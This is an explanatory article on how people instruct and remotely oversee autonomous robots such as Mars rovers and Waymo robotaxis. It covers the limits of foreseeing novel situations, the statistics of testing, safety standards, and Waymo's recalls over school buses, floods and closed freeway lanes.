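# Can Written Rules and Remote Oversight Prepare Autonomous Robots for Unforeseen Conditions?

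## How do people instruct and oversee a robot that works far away?

People guide Mars rovers, driverless taxis and other autonomous robots in two ways. Engineers write instructions into the software in advance, and remote staff send corrections while the robot is working. But an instruction covers only what its author had in mind, or what follows from it, and a correction takes time to arrive.

NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 to collect rock samples, receives commands from Earth about once a sol, a Martian day of about 24 hours and 40 minutes. *The Cyborg Astrobiologist*, written when the rovers Spirit and Opportunity were new, describes a similar schedule, in which practically all of a sol's commands reached each rover before it woke from its overnight rest. A radio signal needs only about 10 to 40 minutes to travel to Mars and back, but Gross, Briggs and colleagues,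 in *Advances in Robotic, Human, and Autonomous Systems for Missions of Space Exploration*, put the practical wait in 2002 at about a day, because the data had to wait for a relay satellite. Until new commands arrive, the rover has to handle whatever happens without help from Earth.

Waymo's taxis had driven more than 100 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by December 2025, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's account of a San Francisco power cut. A car can contact a remote worker within seconds. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the worker sends a signal about the safest action rather than driving the car, and the car typically proceeds on its own.

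The taxi and the robot on Mars both need instructions that cover what they will meet and, when those fall short, correction that arrives in time. The taxi is clearly better placed to get timely correction. But its instructions are probably less likely to cover what it meets, because a city street, unlike Mars, is full of people with plans of their own.

### Rules, methods and learned behaviour

A robot repeatedly senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, and each action changes what it senses next. Murphy (2019), in *Telesystems*, a set of slides for her robotics textbook, divides decisions between a reactive layer, which handles low-level skills such as swerving, and a deliberative layer, which reasons with symbols. People can give instructions at any of these points, and different forms of instruction fail in different ways.

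The simplest kind of instruction is a rule for a specific situation. For example, Waymo's cars treat a traffic signal that has lost power as a four-way stop. When a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, by Waymo's count. Some cars also requested confirmation from a person, and some of the answers came late. Waymo had this rule because someone there had thought of dark signals. If nobody had, writing the other rules more carefully would not have filled the gap.

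Engineers also write methods that compute an answer. Crandall and Goodrich, in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, give an example small enough to follow in full. Their robot carries a ring of 16 sonars, which measure the distance to the nearest object in each direction. An operator, or another program, suggests a heading. The robot picks the seven sonars that point closest to that heading and lets each of them vote:

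- If the way is clear for more than 65 inches, the sonar votes for its own direction.
- If something stands within 40 inches, it votes against. For a distance d, the vote is R × (d − 40)/40, where R is a fixed weight between 0 and 1, so the vote runs from zero at 40 inches to −R at contact.
- Between those distances it stays neutral.

The robot chooses a direction by adding the votes, as vectors of different lengths, to the suggested heading, which has a weight of 1.4. Finally, it predicts where that course leads and rejects it if it would soon take the robot out of the space that the sonars show to be free.

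This method does not refer to chairs or corridors, so it can steer a robot through rooms that Crandall and Goodrich never saw, even though a person wrote every line of it. They left explaining why their chosen weights work well to later research. Perseverance's route planner, ENav, is a much more complex method of the same kind. *Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (2021) explains that ENav ranks candidate paths, and a second program, ACE, then estimates the highest and lowest position each wheel could take along the best of them and judges each path by its worst case.

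Hand-written software can handle situations its author did not foresee if they are new instances of a problem the author understood, but it is limited by the author's idea of that problem. For example, the sonar method takes a long reading to mean free space, so a flight of stairs going down would presumably return a long reading and receive a vote in favour. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for future space robots, calls it a fundamental limitation that today's planetary autonomy is "largely model-based and preconfigured".

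A learned policy determines what a robot does in response to what it senses, and engineers fit it to data or practice instead of writing it out. Learning can take over the whole decision or a small part of it. In *MLNav* (2022), a trained model guides the search towards paths that are likely to be safe, but the hand-written ACE check still has to approve the one the rover takes. The researchers tested the system in simulation on terrain that Perseverance had photographed. They estimated that, on a processor like Perseverance's, it would cut the time for ACE checks by 3.4 seconds, to 1.1 seconds per planning cycle. If the trained model misjudges strange ground, the rover should mostly just lose time. A similar mistake could destroy a robot whose learned policy also controls the wheels, with no separate check.

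### Driving, advising and supervising

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the industry's standard vocabulary, distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance. In remote driving, a distant person does some or all of the driving (steering, braking, accelerating) in real time. In remote assistance, the person supplies information or advice and the vehicle continues to drive itself. In one of the document's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In another, the car meets unannounced roadworks, and the assistant gives it a new path around them.

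California's rules make nearly the same distinction. Under California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a remote assistant may advise the car, revise its goals, or alert it that it needs to fall back to a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Anyone who brakes or steers in real time is a remote driver. The rules date from April 28, 2026, and California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls them the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018. The distinction matters because any lag in the connection delays a remote driver's control of the car, while a car waiting for an assistant can stand still where it is safe to do so.

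The idea of a robot that asks for help is more than thirty years old. *Tele-Assistance for Semi-Autonomous Robots* (Rogers and Murphy, 1994) described a robot that first tried to diagnose and repair a sensing problem on its own. If that failed, it sent a person its sensor images and a log of the explanations it had already tested. Rogers and Murphy hoped this would let one operator look after several robots. But the robot could detect only failures that an engineer had defined beforehand, so its requests for help depended on foresight, a limitation that remains today.

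The wider term for all this is supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, base the term on how a manager works with staff. The manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In their strict sense of the term, people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself uses what it senses to control its actions. A looser sense also covers a computer that only translates an operator's commands into detailed movements, without acting on new information it senses itself. Murphy uses the term more broadly still, for everything from manual control of a robot that is out of sight to full autonomy.

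Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the result. Small adjustments during monitoring are quick, interventions that lead to new instructions take longer, and lessons that change the plan take longest. A rover team plans and instructs for a whole Martian day, so an intervention generally has to wait until the next one. Waymo's staff can intervene during a single trip, and lessons reach the cars later through software updates for the whole fleet. In 1984, the workshop behind the report thought people were far better than computers at managing nonroutine circumstances, partly because engineers could not express in numbers what good control would mean there. Computers have improved greatly since then, but faster computers do not remove the difficulty of specifying good control.

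### Autonomy as a division of decisions

Sorting a robot's decisions by type is more useful than ranking robots from remote-controlled to independent. SAE International's standard for driving automation has levels from 0 to 5, but it describes them as "nominal, rather than ordinal" because Level 4 assigns the jobs differently from Level 3 and is not better. The standard also avoids the word "autonomous" for driving systems, in part because the word obscures whether a car depends on outside help. It borrows a three-way split of driving decisions from research on human drivers. Strategic decisions are about whether, where and by what route to travel. Tactical decisions concern speed, overtaking and lane changes, and operational decisions are split-second corrections. In a driverless taxi, the passenger picks the destination, the car handles the traffic, and a remote assistant occasionally makes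 a tactical decision.

People control some parts of the Perseverance rover more closely than others. The rover has driven about 90% of its distance autonomously, according to *Planetary Exploration 3.0*. But engineers on Earth decide where its arm goes, and they use detailed models to check each movement for collisions before the rover carries it out. The arm carries an X-ray instrument called PIXL. *Adaptive sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance rover* (2024) describes how the instrument's software analyses data on board and adapts its measurements to what it finds.

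Operators can also change how they divide the work with the rover from one drive to the next. *Overcoming the Challenges of Solar Rover Autonomy* (2018) lists the modes that the older rover Curiosity started with. In a blind drive, it carries out commanded movements and estimates its position from how far its wheels have turned. In auto-navigation, it receives a distant waypoint, stops often to survey the ground with stereo cameras, and picks its own safe path. A third mode, the slowest, uses camera images to track the rover's actual motion in places where the wheels may slip.

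Percentages of autonomous distance need some care, because the small share of the distance that people handle may include much of the difficulty. Murphy mentions a drive from Pittsburgh to San Diego in the mid-1990s in which a car covered about 98% of the distance autonomously, but people took over for some of the awkward parts, such as getting on and off the interstate. The same caution applies to Perseverance's 90%, since *Planetary Exploration 3.0* adds that operations outside the normal routine remain beyond current onboard autonomy.

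Crandall and Goodrich point out that when an operator turns from one robot to another, the neglected robot is in much the same position as one with a slow radio link. For a robot in trouble, the delay runs from the event to the arrival of a person's correction. It includes the signal's travel time, the wait for someone to become free and the time that person needs to think.

### What counts as a novel situation

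Designers limit what a robot has to handle by defining an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they intend the system to work, such as roads, weather, speeds and times of day. One example from SAE International is a system for controlled-access freeways with good lane markings, in slow traffic and fair weather. If conditions fall outside its domain, a driverless car should switch to a fallback and stop safely.

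A robot can meet surprises inside its domain. SAE International places its unannounced roadworks inside the car's domain, for example. Conditions outside the domain may be familiar, since engineers may exclude snow precisely because they know it well. A novel situation is a condition that neither the robot's rules nor its training data anticipated. *NovPhy* (2023) reports a broader definition from SAIL-ON, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, which covers situations that violate "implicit or explicit assumptions" in the robot's model of the world. Most of the difficulty comes from the implicit assumptions, because nobody can list assumptions that they never noticed making. Novelty also depends on the robot, as *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) stresses. A dark traffic signal is routine for a Waymo car, which has a rule for it, but might be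 novel for a car without that rule.

The clearest case is a new object, meaning one of a type that the robot's software has no category for. Any rule that needs the category won't work for that object. A method such as the sonar vote may still work, since an unknown obstacle returns an echo like any other.

New combinations of familiar things are harder to handle. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) discusses a truck carrying traffic lights as cargo and a billboard with a picture of a stop sign. The car's detector correctly identifies the lights and the sign. Cars should normally obey both, but not when they are cargo or part of a billboard. General knowledge does not always help a model recognize this exception. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, classified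 a stop sign on a billboard as normal and interpreted it as a useful safety reminder.

A familiar problem can become a new one when it occurs many times at once. A dark traffic signal was a familiar condition for Waymo's cars, but when thousands went dark together in San Francisco, the people who respond to the cars' requests faced a new situation. Waymo wrote that their procedure had been effective in smaller outages.

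Finally, a familiar thing can change its meaning while looking the same. SAE International, in a different context, gives the example of a police officer announcing over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a particular stop sign. *NovGrid* (2022), a test environment for software agents, includes a version of this problem in which a familiar action starts to have a different effect. Rovers face the problem on Mars, where sand that looks safe may not be. *Overcoming the Challenges of Solar Rover Autonomy* notes that slip is very hard to predict from images but fairly simple to measure once it is happening, so a rover may have to drive onto dangerous sand before it can detect the danger.

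## Can designers or testers find every situation in advance?

Outside very restricted settings, designers cannot list every situation a robot will meet, and testers cannot find all the ones missing from the list. Missing situations matter less if the robot can act well in them anyway, so it helps to know roughly how many there are and how many of them a general rule can cover.

### Why the list never ends

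John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, ran into this difficulty when he tried to express common sense in logic. *Circumscription* gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and fit each other. A writer can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to use, and someone will still think of another. No practical list of conditions guarantees that an action will succeed, which McCarthy called the qualification problem. A driverless taxi's rule for pulling over has the same weakness. The kerb must be free and stopping there must be legal, but the space should also not be under water, full of wet concrete, or in front of a fire station whose doors are opening.

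McCarthy proposed that a program should assume nothing prevents an action unless the facts it has imply otherwise. In one of his examples, a program that plans to move one block onto another has a list of things that would prevent the move, such as another block already sitting on top. If none of them follows from the facts, the program concludes that the move will work. A new fact can overturn this conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic adding premises never invalidates a conclusion. McCarthy acknowledged that the program's conclusion is a conjecture, correct only if the program has taken every relevant fact into account. A robot arm that reasons this way can act, but its plan will fail if, unknown to the program, someone has glued the block to the table.

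The frame problem is how to specify what an action changes without also listing everything it doesn't. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, one rule gives an object's colour after it is painted and another gives its position after it is moved. If someone paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden, the two rules do not imply that it is still blue, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. Programmers can add a rule for each property that an action leaves unchanged, but M actions and N properties require almost M × N such rules, or nearly 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties. The usual remedy is to assume by default that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise. Logicians needed years to make this work, but the technical problem is now more or less solved.

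In *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett imagines a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is also on the wagon and comes with it. The designers then build a robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. Its bomb explodes just after it has proved that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls. Their last robot sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant, and it is still listing the irrelevant ones when its bomb goes off.

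What is relevant depends on the task. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, the relevant result is that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that the shelf is now clear if it is cleaning the cupboard. Designers can write down what is relevant to each job, which works well while the jobs and the surroundings stay fixed. The frame problem mainly affects robots that reason with stored sentences, which many modern robots do not. The qualification problem is harder to avoid because any robot that acts presumes that nothing unusual will interfere.

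*Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) gives five practical reasons why engineers cannot predict everything an autonomous system will encounter. A company can partly address two of them. Developers skip unlikely events to save time, which the company can reduce by spending more on analysis. Successful products also end up in places the developers don't know, unless the company keeps its robots to a few cities. The other three reasons are harder to address. People invent new objects after the robot has left the factory, and its owner may not install updates. Attackers look for what the developers overlooked, and circumstances combine in more ways than anyone can check.

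If 20 conditions, such as rain, low sun, a faded lane line or a cyclist, can each be present or absent, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations. With 30 conditions, there are 2^30 = 1,073,741,824. At one simulated test per second, testing every combination would take about 12 days for 20 conditions and 34 years for 30. A thousand computers would cut the 34 years to about 12 days, but adding ten more conditions would cancel the gain.

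These totals overstate the problem somewhat, because many combinations never occur or make no difference. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) sorted recordings of two people wearing motion sensors by 14 activities, six ranges of sensor tilt and three levels of intensity. Only 78 of the 252 possible combinations appeared. Testers also need far fewer tests if they assume that failures come from two conditions acting together. Eight well-chosen tests cover every possible setting of every pair among 20 conditions.

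But all of this applies only to conditions someone has already listed. Marron and colleagues suggest ways to lengthen the list. Designers of a car for a quiet suburb can imagine it in a medieval alley packed with tourists and ask which of the problems there could also occur in the suburb. If the pedestrians in a simulation all behave alike, the designers can ask what the car should do about a street juggler or a drunken brawl. Such exercises probably find many new conditions, and they need few resources. But they depend on someone's imagination, so developers also test in the real world.

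### What test miles can show

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of failing in every mile, and what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were any higher, n miles without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this result the rule of three, and it gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n after n miles without a failure.

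*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show that they are no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. That is the best case, and measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Less severe outcomes need far less driving because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the rule of three gives just under 4 million miles without an injury.

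Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies cannot prove a car is safe by test driving it before release. Fleets are much larger now. Waymo's 100 million driverless miles are more than a third of the 275 million miles, and 2,000 cars on Kalra and Paddock's schedule would cover the whole distance in under eight months. But Waymo drove many of its miles after release, with paying passengers. The original conclusion still holds for a company with a new system and a small fleet.

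Safety engineers have raised other objections. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that Kalra and Paddock did not mention two aerospace papers that preceded theirs by almost 25 years. In the same exchange, Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, called the report dated because researchers have since explored the limits of such calculations. One limit is that the derivation requires p to stay the same. A software update changes the car, and a new city or a snowy winter changes the driving conditions, so strictly the count of miles has to restart after each of these changes.

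Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* finds such best-case calculations useful for exposing overoptimistic safety claims, but considers it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to what engineers could claim beforehand. Engineers take many precautions when developing a car, so they already have some confidence in it when the test miles begin. This is a fair point, and fewer miles may be enough. But it is less reassuring for novel situations, because much of that earlier confidence comes from analysing situations the engineers foresaw.

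A low failure rate over the whole test is also weak evidence about any one rare situation. If a situation occurs once in 10 million miles on average, 10 million miles of testing has a 37% chance of missing it. Missing one such situation might not matter much, but there may be a great many of them.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Suppose a city contains 1,000 kinds of rare situation, and a car meets each kind once every 10 million miles on average. The car will then meet one of them about every 10,000 miles, or about 1,000 times in 10 million miles of testing. By the end of testing, some kinds will have occurred several times, about 368 will have occurred exactly once, and about 368 will not have occurred at all. The chance that the next rare situation is of a new kind will therefore still be about 37%.

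The testers do not know that there are 1,000 kinds, so they cannot calculate the 37% this way. They can still estimate it by dividing the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the log by the number of encounters, which gives 368/1,000, or about 37%. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) traces this method, called the Good–Turing estimate, to the statistician I. J. Good and to Alan Turing.

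This estimate works because the share of one-off encounters in the log measures how often recent experience was new. An encounter picked at random would have been new to the rest of the log if its kind appears only once. A kind with probability p appears exactly once in n encounters with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1), so the expected share of one-off encounters is the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1) over all kinds. The expected total probability of the kinds missing from the log is the sum of p(1 − p)^n, which is almost the same when n is large.

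McCarthy had doubted that probability could help with his river-crossing puzzle. He argued that people solve it without ever considering a bridge or a sea monster, so they have no set of possibilities to assign probabilities to. Good and Turing's method answers part of this objection, because it estimates the total probability of all the unseen kinds of events without anyone having to name them. It cannot tell an engineer what to prepare for or how dangerous the unseen kinds are. It also assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones, so an estimate from Phoenix would not apply to a snowy city.

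Someone must also decide what counts as a type of situation. "Object in the road" might appear thousands of times in a log, while "mattress in the road at dusk" appears once. Pal and colleagues study this effect with a measure they call blind-spot mass, the total probability of all types with fewer than a chosen number of examples in the data. When they divided their motion-sensor data into fine types, about 95% of the probability belonged to types with fewer than five examples. They found about the same figure in the records of 275 hospital admissions, sorted by main diagnosis.

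It would be a mistake to apply the 95% to robots. If 275 patients have many different diagnoses, most diagnoses will have only a few patients, whatever the hospital is like. Pal and colleagues also calculated their results from the frequencies in the data, which gives a type that never appeared a probability of zero. The measure is more useful for splitting up a system's accuracy:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-covered types + B × accuracy on the rest

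B, the blind-spot mass, is the share of cases that belong to thinly covered types. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that B is 5%, and that a system is right 99.9% of the time on well-covered types and 90% of the time on the rest. It errs in about 0.6% of cases, and about 84% of those errors come from the thinly covered types. Engineers can reduce these errors by collecting more examples, which makes B smaller. They can also build a system that does better on types it has hardly seen, without knowing what those types are.

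### How safety standards treat unknown hazards

The main standards for automated vehicles do not require a complete list of situations. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, but the system's specification has a gap or the system performs less well than its job requires. An example would be a car that stops for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard.

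ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers test the known scenarios directly. For the unknown hazardous ones, they must estimate the remaining risk and judge it against criteria they set earlier. When testing or service reveals a previously unknown hazard, engineers can change the system, restrict where it operates or hand control to someone else. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes the aim as reducing both the known and the unknown hazardous scenarios with each round of work. The process continues after release, and the standard includes a section on what to observe during operation.

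The standard's goal is the absence of "unreasonable risk", which allows for some risk that nobody has identified. It also covers remote assistance where that could create a hazard, so it treats a remote worker's bad advice as part of the system. It excludes cybersecurity, so it doesn't cover the attackers on Marron and colleagues' list. The first edition, from 2022, is still current. ISO began studying a working draft of the second edition on July 3, 2026.

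UL 4600, an American standard, puts more weight on argument. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. The developer must write a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), gives long lists of prompts so that developers do not overlook problems that others have already met. These lists cannot include hazards that the people who wrote them had never thought of, so UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements in service that can reveal when an assumption in the safety case is false. The third edition, from March 2023,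 is the most recent and added driverless trucks.

Under both standards, a developer can admit that unknown hazards remain and still put the vehicle on the road. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the vehicle behaves when it encounters one.

### Rules that do not list situations

A good rule may treat millions of situations alike, so counting situations can make the problem look worse than it is. Marron and colleagues describe drivers in Japan who saw the 2011 tsunami approaching and turned around. The drivers did not need a rule about tsunamis, since "get away from danger" was enough. Marron and colleagues propose giving robots similar general rules, including one to slow down when the robot cannot make sense of what is happening. Separate definitions would set out what counts as danger or confusion, and what slowing down means for each machine. A car on a highway would reduce its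 speed, while a delivery robot in a factory could stop at once.

This is a real improvement, but it moves part of the difficulty into the definitions. A car will turn away from a tsunami only if its software classifies a wall of water as dangerous. Marron and colleagues suggest letting software record an object's properties even when it has no category for the object. A rule about anything large and approaching fast would then apply to the wave, if the sensors measure its size and speed correctly.

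Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, took a more radical approach in the 1980s by building robots that did not reason from a stored description of the world. In his early designs, a low layer of control turned sensor readings directly into movements away from obstacles. Higher layers added wandering and exploring, and all the layers ran at once. Such a robot does not need to deduce what its last action left unchanged, because it can sense its surroundings again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logical frame problem plays no part in the daily work of researchers in this tradition. The robot also needs no list of obstacles, because it steers around a chair, a suitcase or a fallen statue in the same way, much as Crandall and Goodrich's sonar method does.

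The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI based on stored symbols, agreed with part of this approach. But he argued that Brooks's robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they respond to a fixed set of features and cannot detect when the meaning of a feature changes. Brooks had decided what was relevant when he chose the sensors and connected them to the motors. If an obstacle returns no echo, a sonar robot has nothing to react to. A simple avoidance layer also treats a person about to step forward like a post, so it cannot leave extra room before the person moves. A robot at walking pace can often correct itself in time, but a car at highway speed has to allow for what others might do next.

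Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is an attempt to do this with a handful of general rules. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, set it out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The rules cover following, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and the duty to avoid a crash when it is possible to do so without causing another. The rule for following another car gives a minimum distance d:

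d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. The rear car takes a time t to react and might accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at no more than B. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

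For two cars travelling at 20 metres per second, or about 45 miles per hour, with illustrative values of t = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the formula gives 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the rear car keeps that distance and the assumptions hold, it will not hit the front car, whatever made the front car brake, whether a dog, a mattress or a street parade. Nobody has to foresee the reason, so for this type of crash a few numbers replace the million combinations of the earlier example. Perseverance's check on its wheels similarly covers many situations by reasoning from the worst case within fixed limits.

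This is the best reply to the argument from endless lists, and for following distance it largely succeeds. But the designers still have to choose the limits, and an unusual situation can fall outside them. If an unnoticed patch of oil reduces the rear car's braking from 4 to 3, the safe distance rises to about 59 metres. If the front car hits a wall and stops dead, the last term disappears and the distance becomes 65 metres. If designers assumed the worst every time, the car would leave gaps that other drivers keep filling, and it might hardly get through heavy traffic. So they have to decide which behaviour of other people is reasonable to expect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there would be no crashes if everyone followed the rules, but a car that follows them can still be in a crash when others break them, even though it may not be to blame.

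The formula also takes the other car's position and speed as given. Campbell (2011), in *Intelligent Autonomy in Robotic Systems*, describes how Cornell University's driverless car slammed on its brakes 53 times during a 2007 DARPA competition, though it was one of only six cars to finish. Eighteen of those stops happened near a single concrete barrier that stuck out from its neighbours, because the car's software identified the barrier as another car. Braking would have been the right response if a car had been there. Identifying a car as part of a barrier could be much more dangerous, because a rule about following other cars would not apply to it.

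## What has happened when driverless taxis met conditions their designers missed?

US law requires manufacturers to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so Waymo has had to describe in public documents how its taxis went wrong. Each report is for a recall, but no car has to return to a workshop. Waymo owns the whole fleet and fixes defects by updating the software or restricting where the cars drive.

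Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's recalls dealt with school buses, flooded roads, closed freeway lanes and people directing traffic by hand. Earlier recalls involved low-speed collisions with chains, gates and telephone poles, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Learner drivers know about all of these things, and Waymo's software already had a response to at least some of them. The designers had often missed how a response would work in particular circumstances or alongside other instructions.

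### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then set off again too early. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. It came from two priorities that are both sensible. A car should stay where it is while a school bus has its lights flashing or its arm out. A car should also avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which for Waymo include public buses and school buses. The priorities came into conflict as follows:

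1. The car stops, or starts to stop, for the school bus.
2. Its software predicts what the bus and other road users intend to do.
3. From these predictions, the software concludes that the car may be blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The feature against blocking such vehicles makes the car move.
5. The car passes the bus while the lights are still flashing or the arm is still out.

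The feature in the fourth step existed before the fault appeared. Waymo had changed the second step by introducing a new prediction method in a software release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars had not shown this behaviour under the old method, though the two priorities could presumably have conflicted all along.

An engineer who reviewed either priority alone would probably have approved it, and one who tested the new prediction method on ordinary traffic might have found it better than the old one. To catch the fault in advance, someone had to test the new predictions beside a stopped school bus and check how another feature used them.

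The first event Waymo traced to the fault happened on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. All the cars received new software between November 5 and 17. Waymo knew of 12 police citations related to the fault and no collisions.

The new software prioritizes staying stopped for the bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. This settles one conflict, but designers have to notice and settle every other conflict between priorities too. A car with 20 priorities would have 190 pairs to check. The fix also could not prevent a separate error in January 2026, when a car passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer.

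### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Quartz (2026) places the event in San Antonio, during extreme weather. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down but kept going. Waymo said that on faster roads, its cars "may slow but not stop" for such water.

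The car perceived the water well enough but responded wrongly. Slowing down is right for a puddle, and Marron and colleagues' general rule recommends it when a robot cannot make sense of its surroundings. But deep water can make a car uncontrollable even at low speed, so a car that cannot judge the depth needs to stop before reaching the water. Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous because of the traffic behind, which may be why the fault appeared on faster roads, although Waymo did not give a reason.

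Waymo first responded by narrowing its cars' operational design domain. On the day of the event, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated May 11, described the final remedy as still under development. In the meantime, the restrictions made the cars less likely to encounter deep water but did not improve how they would respond to it.

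### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of driving on freeways autonomously. Problems with closures began in Phoenix the following April. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones once on April 11 and five times on April 19. These closures were planned, so the cars could in principle have had information about them before setting out. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures.

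On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for active construction. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In the second case, as in the school bus fault, the software would have pursued a sensible aim when something else should have taken priority. A car avoiding a hazard in its own lane might treat the empty lane behind the cones as an escape route. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told reporters that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, according to The Washington Times (2026).

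Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. In June, it recalled 3,871 vehicles and installed software intended to recognize construction zones better, weigh them more heavily against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. The company also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone. It began resuming freeway driving on June 25, and every driverless car had the new software by June 29. Passenger trips on freeways resumed gradually from late July.

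Waymo's cars also began entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones.

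Also in early November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break. In a traffic break, police drive slowly in front of traffic to hold it back, usually because of something on the road ahead. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. Drivers can normally pass a slow car, but the correct response here depended on understanding why the police were driving slowly.

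On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, saying they "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). The DMV cited the traffic break and three cars that had entered a construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) dates the Burlingame entries to November 5, while the recall lists three entries on November 9. These may be the same event. Waymo said the recent incidents the DMV flagged caused no injuries or collisions.

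Waymo then paused all driverless freeway trips, which it had been running in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. It continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and to run its taxi service on other streets.

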